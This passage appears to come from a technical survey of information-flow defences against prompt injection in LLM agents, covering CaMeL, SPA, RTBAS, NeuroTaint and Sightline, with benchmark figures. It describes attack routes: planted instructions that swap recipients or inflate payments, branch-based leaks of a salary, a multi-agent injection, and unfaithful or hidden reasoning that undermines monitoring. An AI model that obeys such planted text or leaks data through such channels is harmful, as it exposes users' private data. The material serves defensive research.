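3. When the program has to interpret free text, it calls an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
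4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

Every value has two tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities. One lists the value's sources and the other lists its permitted readers.

Suppose Maya asks the assistant to send Tom her team's total pay and then answer Lena's question about a price. She types both addresses. With simplified tool names, the planner might write:

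```
pay     = read_table("salaries.xlsx")
total   = sum(pay["monthly_pay"])
send_email(to="tom@office.example", body=total)

message = get_last_email(sender="lena@partner.example")
product = ask_isolated_model(
    f"Which product does this ask about? {message}",
    ProductName)
prices  = read_table("prices.xlsx")
price   = prices[product]
send_email(to="lena@partner.example", body=price)
```

The office's email policy requires that the address come from Maya and that the recipient be a permitted reader of the body. The interpreter computes these tags as it runs the program:

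| Variable | Computed from | Original sources | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `pay` | File read | Salary file | Maya, Tom |
| `total` | `pay` | Salary file | Maya, Tom |
| `message` | Mailbox read | Lena's email | Maya, Lena |
| `product` | `message`, through the isolated model | Lena's email | Maya, Lena |
| `prices` | File read | Price list | Everyone |
| `price` | `prices` and `product` | Price list, Lena's email | Maya, Lena |

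Tom may read `total` and Lena may read `price`, so both emails go out. An agent with a single context label would have to refuse the email to Lena, because it had already read the salary file.

As in FIDES, a hidden instruction in Lena's email can only make the isolated model choose the wrong product. Lena might then get the wrong price, but not a salary, because that model can't access `pay`.

The policy also checks the address because isolating the planner doesn't protect the data that the program passes along. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), Simon Willison acknowledges that his Dual LLM pattern has this flaw. If a program extracts a recipient's address from an email, hostile text in the email can substitute the attacker's address without changing any of the program's steps. CaMeL's tags show that the address came from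 the email, so the policy can refuse the call or ask the user.

### Exact steps and coarse steps

The table records exactly which values each ordinary step used, because the interpreter ran those steps itself, including the addition and the price lookup. But the table may list a source that made no difference to the result. For example, `0 * total` is always zero, but the result would still have the salary file as a source. The tags also can't be more specific than the labels on the tools' results.

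The interpreter can't follow what happens inside the isolated model, so, as in FIDES, the answer gets the combined restrictions of everything in the question. The planner could have written a lazier program:

```
answer = ask_isolated_model(
    f"Answer {message} using {prices} and {pay}", str)
send_email(to="lena@partner.example", body=answer)
```

The permitted readers of `answer` are

{Maya, Lena} ∩ everyone ∩ {Maya, Tom} = {Maya}.

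The policy blocks this email even if the answer is "4,200" and the model copied it from the price list. This is the same overtainting that a context label causes, but it affects only `answer` and whatever the program computes from it. The program can still send an email containing `price` afterwards.

How precisely CaMeL tracks lineage therefore depends on the program the planner writes. The record is exact if the program looks up the price in code, but coarse if it gives both files to the isolated model.

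### Conditions and loops

The tags in the table don't yet cover implicit flows, such as the one in this condition:

```
if pay["Tom"] > 4000:
    send_email(to="lena@partner.example", body=prices)
```

The body is public, but Lena can infer from the email's arrival that Tom earns more than €4,000. CaMeL's strict mode, meant for such cases, also propagates control dependencies, according to *PolicySniff* (2026). Everything inside the branch then depends on the condition as well as on its own inputs. The email therefore depends on Tom's pay, so the policy blocks it.

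Loops need the same treatment, because the number of repetitions can reveal a secret. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. Anyone who can read the site's access log can find the number by counting the requests. In strict mode, every call in the loop counts as depending on that number. Tallam and Miller recommend switching to strict mode automatically for such loops and limiting how often they can repeat. Strict mode also leads to more refusals. In a loop over incoming emails, for instance, every action counts as depending on text from strangers.

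Strict mode still misses some flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that CaMeL updates a variable's tags only on the branch that actually runs. Here is their example adapted to Maya's office:

```
low  = True
high = True
if pay["Tom"] > 4000:
    low = False
if low:
    high = False
if high:
    send_email(to="lena@partner.example", body=prices)
```

Tom earns €4,200, so the program sets `low` to false and restricts it to Maya and Tom. The next condition fails, so the interpreter skips `high = False`, `high` stays true and public, and Lena gets the email. If Tom earned €3,900, `high` would become false and Lena would get nothing. She can therefore tell whether Tom earns more or less than €4,000, although no restricted variable directly controlled the email.

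An honest user's request wouldn't require the planner to write such a program, and hostile data can't change the program the planner writes. But the example shows that CaMeL's strict mode doesn't guarantee noninterference. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove a form of noninterference for every program in it. Timing, errors and repeated attempts can still leak information from systems of this kind.

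### Results on AgentDojo

Tallam and Miller say CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, a figure from its first evaluation in 2025. As a rough comparison, Costa and colleagues' basic planner, using GPT-4o without policy checks, completed about 84% that year.

CaMeL also needs more tokens than an undefended agent: 2.82 times as many for input and 2.73 times as many for output on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). Some of the extra work can go to a cheaper model, because extracting a product name is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that an office could even run the isolated model on its own computers. The company that provides the planner would then never receive the salary file.

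Later researchers have repeated the benchmark with other models. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks, and compared it with CaMeLoT, their extension that checks the program before it runs. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks:

| Setting | Completed by CaMeL | Program failed under both systems | Blocked by both systems | Completed only by CaMeLoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
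| Slack | 6 of 21 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Banking | 6 of 16 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Travel | 9 of 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Office work | 28 of 40 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Travel tasks failed mostly because the program didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planners to reduce such failures. For the Slack and banking tasks that the policies blocked, a stronger planner would help only if a different program could do the task without breaking the policies. In a separate test by Garby and colleagues, turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's completion rate on banking tasks.

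*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a lower task completion rate for an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, which completed 29 of the 97 tasks. In the 629 runs with an attack, no attack succeeded, and this version completed the user's task 195 times.

CaMeL's policies can also block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines its rule for sending money, which requires that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to read all the payment details. The rule blocks a legitimate request to pay a bill if the account number is in the bill. But if the user asks to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a hostile page can inflate the amount. The rule allows that payment because it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

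### Tasks that reveal their own next step

A program written in advance works for Maya's request because she knows roughly what Lena wants. But suppose Lena's email asks for a price and for a meeting on Thursday if Maya is free. The program contains no calendar step, so the assistant answers only the question about price.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six AgentDojo tasks that require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this, across shopping, GitHub and daily life. For example, a shopping site might require the agent to log in before paying, then email it a one-time code. CaMeL completed none of the new tasks with any of four models, while undefended GPT-4o completed 53.3%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL either, but an agent that did nothing would have scored the same.

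The result shows that AgentDojo misses most of the failures that a fixed plan can cause. It doesn't show how often an office assistant would get stuck, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly.

Xiang and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for the planner to write branches for things that might go wrong. If a billing service has moved to a new address, the agent has to read the new documentation before it can write the next call. When an agent fixes failing software tests, each repair can produce an error that nobody predicted. Extra branches also give an attacker more options, since hostile data can influence which branch runs.

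*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer and measured a total cost of $5.40 across 17 tasks. The planner accounted for most of the cost because it had to write long programs covering the different ways each task might unfold.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents need to revise their plans during a task, and that a model will have to make some of the security decisions this requires. They suggest giving that model only structured information, such as a proposed change to the plan, and keeping raw web pages and emails away from it. This would reduce an attacker's influence, but they accept that relying on a model rules out a complete formal guarantee.

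### When one agent instructs another

Lineage can also get lost when a program passes text to a second agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database.

The first agent retrieved the records without its planner reading them, and the coordinating agent had an isolated model summarise them. The coordinating agent's program then inserted the summary into a request for a third agent to send it. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, even though it contained untrusted data passed on from another agent, so it read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker.

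Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data separately, with the data's tags attached. The receiving planner reads only the instructions. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with separate channels. They turned off data policies in these tests, so the figures measure whether attackers could change the agents' actions and are weak evidence about leaks through permitted emails.

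### SPA: keeping labels from one request to the next

An assistant also has to use results it stored earlier. If the new planner reads them, it may read a hidden instruction too. SPA, published in August 2026, lets the planner choose a stored result without seeing its contents.

When SPA finishes a request, it stores three things for each result:

- the value itself
- its confidentiality and integrity labels
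- a description of its format, its meaning and the request that produced it

The next planner gets only descriptions of the tool results. An earlier planner wrote each result's meaning before any tool ran, so text in the results couldn't influence that part of the description.

Suppose that on Monday the assistant calculates the total pay of Maya's team. On Tuesday, Maya asks it to send "yesterday's total" to Tom. The planner finds a matching description and writes a step to retrieve the value. The value comes back with its label, so SPA permits an internal email but would reject a plan to send the total to a partner. SPA sets one confidentiality limit for each tool, so the office would need separate tools for internal and partner email. CaMeL's policies can check the individual recipient.

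#### Checking the whole plan first

For each request, SPA's planner writes one complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask the isolated model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. SPA works out the labels for the entire plan before any tool runs. Each step in a branch gets the label of the condition, and SPA checks both branches no matter which one will run. A variable created inside a branch doesn't exist outside it, and a plan can't change an outer variable from inside a branch, so the trick with `low` and `high` doesn't work.

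CaMeLoT also checks plans in advance, but it returns any errors to the planner, which can then revise the plan. SPA instead ends the request after a failed check, so a planner can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. CaMeLoT's checks could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies about trust. The other six depend on facts that aren't in the plan, such as who can currently open a shared file.

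#### How SPA performed

*SPA* reports tests on AgentDojo and on a new version, AgentDojo-MQ, that splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests. Both sets of tests used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, with 949 attack runs for each configuration.

| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
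| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. The label checks stopped the last four successful attacks on AgentDojo, but they rejected about half of all plans. On AgentDojo-MQ, the benchmark counted two attacks as successful with the checks on, even though SPA had rejected the plans.

Most rejections happened because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. SPA would also reject the reply to Lena under such a rule, since the price depends on her email. A CaMeL policy can require a trusted address while allowing an untrusted body. *SPA* suggests separate rules for each argument to recover some of the lost work.

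The planner was good at choosing stored results from their descriptions. With label checks on, it retrieved a suitable result in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had stored one. The figure falls to 73.4% if we also count cases where nothing had been stored.

The tests don't show how much protection comes from hiding stored values. In another configuration, label checks were off and later planners could read the values, yet attacks succeeded in only 0.6% of runs. The attack mostly targeted the current request and rarely tried to plant something for a later one.

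SPA doesn't solve the problem of adapting within a request. Maya can work around it by reading Lena's email herself and then asking for a meeting on Thursday. Her new request produces a new plan, which SPA treats as trusted. That plan's safety depends on Maya not copying a hostile instruction into her request.

### Replacing the agent loop

CaMeL and SPA both remove the loop in which a model reads each result before choosing the next call. A company can't make that change by putting a proxy in front of a finished agent. As with FIDES, it needs control of the agent's code, and labels and policies for the tools. It also needs an interpreter and a model that can write working programs without seeing the data.

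The planner also has to know the format of each result in advance. The line `price = prices[product]` works only if the tool returns a table that the program can search by product. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which most MCP tools don't declare a format. A program can give an unfamiliar result to the isolated model, but the interpreter then loses the exact lineage.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps the agent loop, so the agent can change its plan after each result. The agent writes code at each turn, and before the code runs, the Scala compiler checks which capabilities it uses. A trusted second model processes classified data without revealing it to the agent. The design keeps the loop, but a developer still has to replace the agent's ordinary tool calls with Scala code.

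## Estimating which inputs influenced a model's output

When CaMeL's program gives a model several sources, the answer gets the joined label of them all, which makes the record of lineage coarse. To justify a narrower label, software can either remove an input before the model writes, or let the model read everything and estimate afterwards which inputs influenced the answer. Removing a salary file, for example, rules out copying from it, whereas an estimate that the model ignored the file may be wrong.

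### Writing the answer again with fewer documents

Suppose the assistant has Lena's email, the price list and the salary file in its context, and it drafts the reply "4,200". Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a way to answer Lena without finding out which file the draft's figure came from:

1. The model writes a draft from the full context.
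2. The system looks for a looser label L′ under which the draft is still almost as likely. For each candidate, it leaves out the documents that L′ doesn't cover and has the model score the same draft again.
3. The model writes a new answer from the documents that remain.
4. The system discards the draft and returns the new answer with the label L′.

The test in step 2 is

U(draft | all documents) − U(draft | documents that L′ covers) ≤ λ,

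where U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and λ is a tolerance.

For Lena's question, the system might try the label {Maya, Lena}, which covers Lena's email and the price list, since both women may read them, but not the salary file. The draft is still likely without the salary file because the price list contains the same figure. The model then writes a new reply without the salary file, and Lena gets "4,200". This figure can't have been copied from the salary file, even if the draft's figure was.

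This protection holds even if step 2 is wrong. If the system drops a document that the answer needed, the new answer may be worse, but it still can't quote that document.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. In the hardest search, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, giving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. Both models identified exactly the right combinations for 86% of questions. In a set of 3,465 news questions, a looser label was possible for 647. The smaller model found it for 57% of these and the larger one for 39%. In about a fifth of the cases where the system loosened a label, it had dropped an article the answer needed.

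In another test with 20 assistant conversations where the untrusted source was unnecessary, the system relabelled the answer as trusted in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one.

The search can require many model calls when many labels are incomparable. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that an application can skip the search if the required output label is already known. If Maya has asked for an email to Lena, the software can remove everything Lena isn't allowed to read and have the model write the email once.

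### Masking at every step of the agent loop

RTBAS, short for Robust Tool-Based Agent System, applies the same principle to each tool call. As Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, describe it, the system divides the conversation into labelled regions and does the following before each call:

1. A screener picks out the regions that seem relevant to the next step.
2. The system joins the labels of those regions into a single label, *l*.
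3. It masks every region whose label *l* doesn't cover.
4. The model reads the masked conversation and proposes a call.
5. The system checks *l* against the tool's policy. If the policy doesn't permit the call, the system asks the user.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the conversation with numbered regions and lists the ones that matter. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it produces the next one. The agent writes a preliminary message, and a small open model measures how strongly that message depends on each region. A neural network trained on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases turns these measurements into yes-or-no decisions. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

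An error rate of 19% would be far too high if the screener alone decided which labels to drop. Masking makes it tolerable because the model can read only what *l* covers. In Maya's session, the screener's mistakes would have these effects:

| Screener's mistake | Label *l* | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks the salary file as relevant to Lena's question | {Maya} | The system asks Maya before it emails Lena |
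| Misses the salary file when Maya asks for her team's total pay | Everyone | The model can't see the salaries and fails to answer |
| Misses the price list when Lena asks for a price | {Maya, Lena} | None, because *l* covers the public price list anyway |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one office case, the developers had labelled text containing a possible injection as trusted, so RTBAS didn't track it. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Completion fell most on Slack tasks, to 22% and 33% respectively. Many of those tasks involve acting on text from untrusted websites, and the test skipped blocked calls instead of asking a user to approve them. The attention screener's results may be inflated because its training cases came from the same benchmark.

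Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 further cases about private data in shopping, payments and flight booking. A system that asks before every call asked unnecessarily in 11 cases. RTBAS asked unnecessarily in three cases with the language-model screener and in six with the attention screener. Each screener also missed four cases where the call needed private data, so RTBAS masked the data instead of asking permission to use it.

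The language-model screener correctly identified the exact kinds of private data involved in a call about 70% of the time. The attention screener was correct 57.3% of the time, barely better than the 56.7% from assuming that everything flows into the call. On banking tasks, each screener roughly doubled the time and cost.

### What the choice of label reveals

Zhong and colleagues' claim that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security holds for copied content. But the screener reads the salary file before it chooses *l*, so its choice can depend on the salaries.

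Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for the assistant to quote Lena the licence price, and to add a line from the salary file if Tom earns more than €4,000. If he does, the screener may mark the file as relevant, and the system holds the email for Maya's approval. Otherwise, the screener may mark it as irrelevant, and the email goes out. Lena can learn something from whether the email arrives, even though it contains no salary in either case. The search for a looser label has the same weakness, because it starts from a draft written with every document in context.

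The operator can close this gap by choosing the label before any model reads the restricted data. Maya named Lena as the recipient, so the software can set the label to {Maya, Lena} and mask the salary file every time. However, it can then no longer use the screener to determine what a less specific request needs.

### Earlier outputs left in the context

Masking a file does little good if its contents remain elsewhere in the conversation. Suppose Maya asks what her team costs, and the assistant answers from the salary file. The system later masks the file before the assistant writes to Lena, but the answer to Maya is still in the context. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, warn that an agent's intermediate outputs and tool results can carry the influence of secrets even when the secrets themselves are no longer in the context.

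RTBAS handles this by labelling its own outputs. A reply gets the label *l* under which the model wrote it, and a tool result gets the join of *l* and the result's own label. The ten o'clock answer therefore gets the label {Maya, Tom}, and the system masks it along with the file. In the published pseudocode, the step that writes the final reply receives the unmasked conversation, which would undo this protection. The paper's formal definition of that step requires the masked conversation, so the pseudocode probably contains a slip.

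Other traces are easier to miss. RTBAS treats any region without a label as public and trusted, so an unlabelled summary of the salaries would stay visible. Maya might also repeat a salary in her next message. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent sends private text to the user's own account, then reads it back through a tool that labels sent messages as public. Masking can also reveal a little, because the placeholder that replaces the text shows the model that something was there.

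To save time, the software that runs a model often stores the model's internal results for text it has already processed. The results for each word depend on the words before it, so deleting the salary file's entries from the middle would leave the file's influence in the results for all later text. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest ordering documents by label, with the most restricted last, so that the system can remove documents from the end and safely reuse the results for the rest. They aimed to improve speed, but the ordering also keeps the removed documents from influencing the reused results.

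### Auditing the log after a run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that reads an agent's log after a run and reports which sources influenced which sensitive tool calls. It doesn't mask anything or block actions such as sending an email.

NeuroTaint arranges the log as a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call, and each link records the data's source and a confidence level for that attribution. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the text's labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the text. If the agent saves a note from a salary file on Monday and uses it in an email on Thursday, the graph still connects the email to the file.

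For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first looks for copied content. It adds a unique marker to each source and searches the call for that marker. It also compares the text directly, using the score

σ = |LCS(source, argument)| ÷ min(|source|, |argument|),

where LCS is the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, and the bars denote length. A score of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match. To catch paraphrases, which a search for known values misses, it then compares the meaning of the argument with the whole source and with small sections of it.

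If the earlier steps find no match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. According to the published prompt, the model makes this prediction without the agent being run again, and it also estimates the confidence score.

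Cai and colleagues tested this on TaintBench, their collection of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contain a flow from a source to a sensitive tool. They ran each five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority result. For comparison, they used a detector based on FIDES, which treats a path from a source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of a flow.

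| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES-based detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content reaches the tool within one session | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Source influences the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Data crosses between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, and the model could know the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |

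Overall, 92.1% of NeuroTaint's alarms were correct, and it found 93.5% of the flows. The same figures for the FIDES-based detector were 50.5% and 54.0%. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per run, and each question to the language model used about 457 tokens.

The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence, because FIDES controls what the planner reads and which calls it may make, while this test scored it as a detector of paths in a log. The detector flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. Those four account for 40 of its 92 missed flows, and the failure looks more like a problem with the setup. If labels were correct and lasted between sessions, a context label would miss none of these flows, but it would also flag every scenario in which the agent had read a source first. On two older benchmarks that score unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and the detector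 performed almost identically.

NeuroTaint's low rate of false alarms may also depend on how the test was configured. Cai and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons of meaning but 0.95 under "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the higher threshold made false alarms less likely in those scenarios. An office couldn't set thresholds this way, because it wouldn't know in advance which cases had no flow.

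NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the output merely shared a topic, which is the most relevant result for Maya. All five characters of the reply "4,200" appear in order in the salary file, so σ = 5 ÷ 5 = 1. If the assistant has opened both files, NeuroTaint would connect the reply to the salary file even when the model copied the number from the price list.

### Signals from inside the model

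Testing whether the reply would change without the salary file fails on the same example. If the model can find "4,200" in either file, removing just one doesn't change the reply, so a test that removes one file at a time would assign no influence to either. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that this happens with any interchangeable copies of the same content.

Removing the salary file before the model writes avoids this problem. Any "4,200" the model then produces couldn't have come from that file, so there is no need to establish where the first one came from.

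Researchers have also tried to measure influence directly with Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which slightly changes the numbers that represent a piece of input text and estimates how much information about that change reaches the next word. In an example from Štorek and colleagues, a hidden instruction in a job application scored 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's instructions. These scores resemble the quantitative labels that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposed. Štorek and colleagues prove that the measure doesn't underestimate the flow, but the proof holds only in the limit of very small changes.

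Xu and colleagues show that measuring a model's response to a small change in an input can miss much of that input's influence. Suppose a model scores "yes" at 20*u* and "no" at 0, where *u* is the input. At *u* = 1, the model is almost certain of "yes", and the sensitivity of its answer to *u* is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸, but at *u* = −1 it answers "no". By this measure, a confident answer to "Does Tom earn more than €4,000?" could seem independent of the salary file that determined it.

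They also prove that weak attention to an input doesn't rule out influence. Their tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, then sets its threshold to miss no more than a chosen share of true flows on average. With a target of 1%, it removed between 44% and 66% of the false flows on four small open models. On AgentDojo, with a target of 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

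The chosen rate is an average over calls that resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can write inputs that don't. Even without an attacker, small risks accumulate over many calls, as they do with errors in tool manifests. If an assistant made 100 calls that each used restricted data, and the tool had an independent 1% chance of missing each flow, the chance of at least one miss would be about 63%.

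An operator could use such a tool as the screener in a system like RTBAS. If the tool missed a flow, the assistant would then usually lack some information it needed, instead of disclosing a salary under a public label.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can look like a record of lineage. For example, before replying to Lena, the assistant might write that the price list gives €4,200 for a licence and that it will quote that figure. An auditor who reads this might conclude that the salary file did not influence the reply.

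But the model wrote that explanation with the salary file in its context, so the explanation's lineage is as uncertain as the email's. A hidden instruction could make the model give a false explanation along with the figure. The model may also use information it never mentions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

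Asking a model directly which documents it used has a related weakness, because the operator gets only the model's own account, however accurate the model is. Siddiqui and colleagues tried this method as a baseline. On the questions with 14 documents, the smaller Llama 2 model named the right combinations 2% of the time and the larger one 13%. In the 20 assistant conversations, the smaller model correctly identified the looser label in 9 cases and the larger one in 16. Siddiqui and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound because the results depend heavily on how one asks, and current models are probably much better at it.

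A model's reasoning is better evidence that a source influenced the output than that it didn't. If the assistant writes that Lena's email asks for the payroll head's salary and that the figure is €4,200, that is a good reason for the gate to stop the reply. A gate can therefore use reasoning to tighten a label, but not to loosen one. The reasoning needs a label too. If the system masks the salary file before the next call, it also has to mask whatever the assistant wrote while the file was visible.
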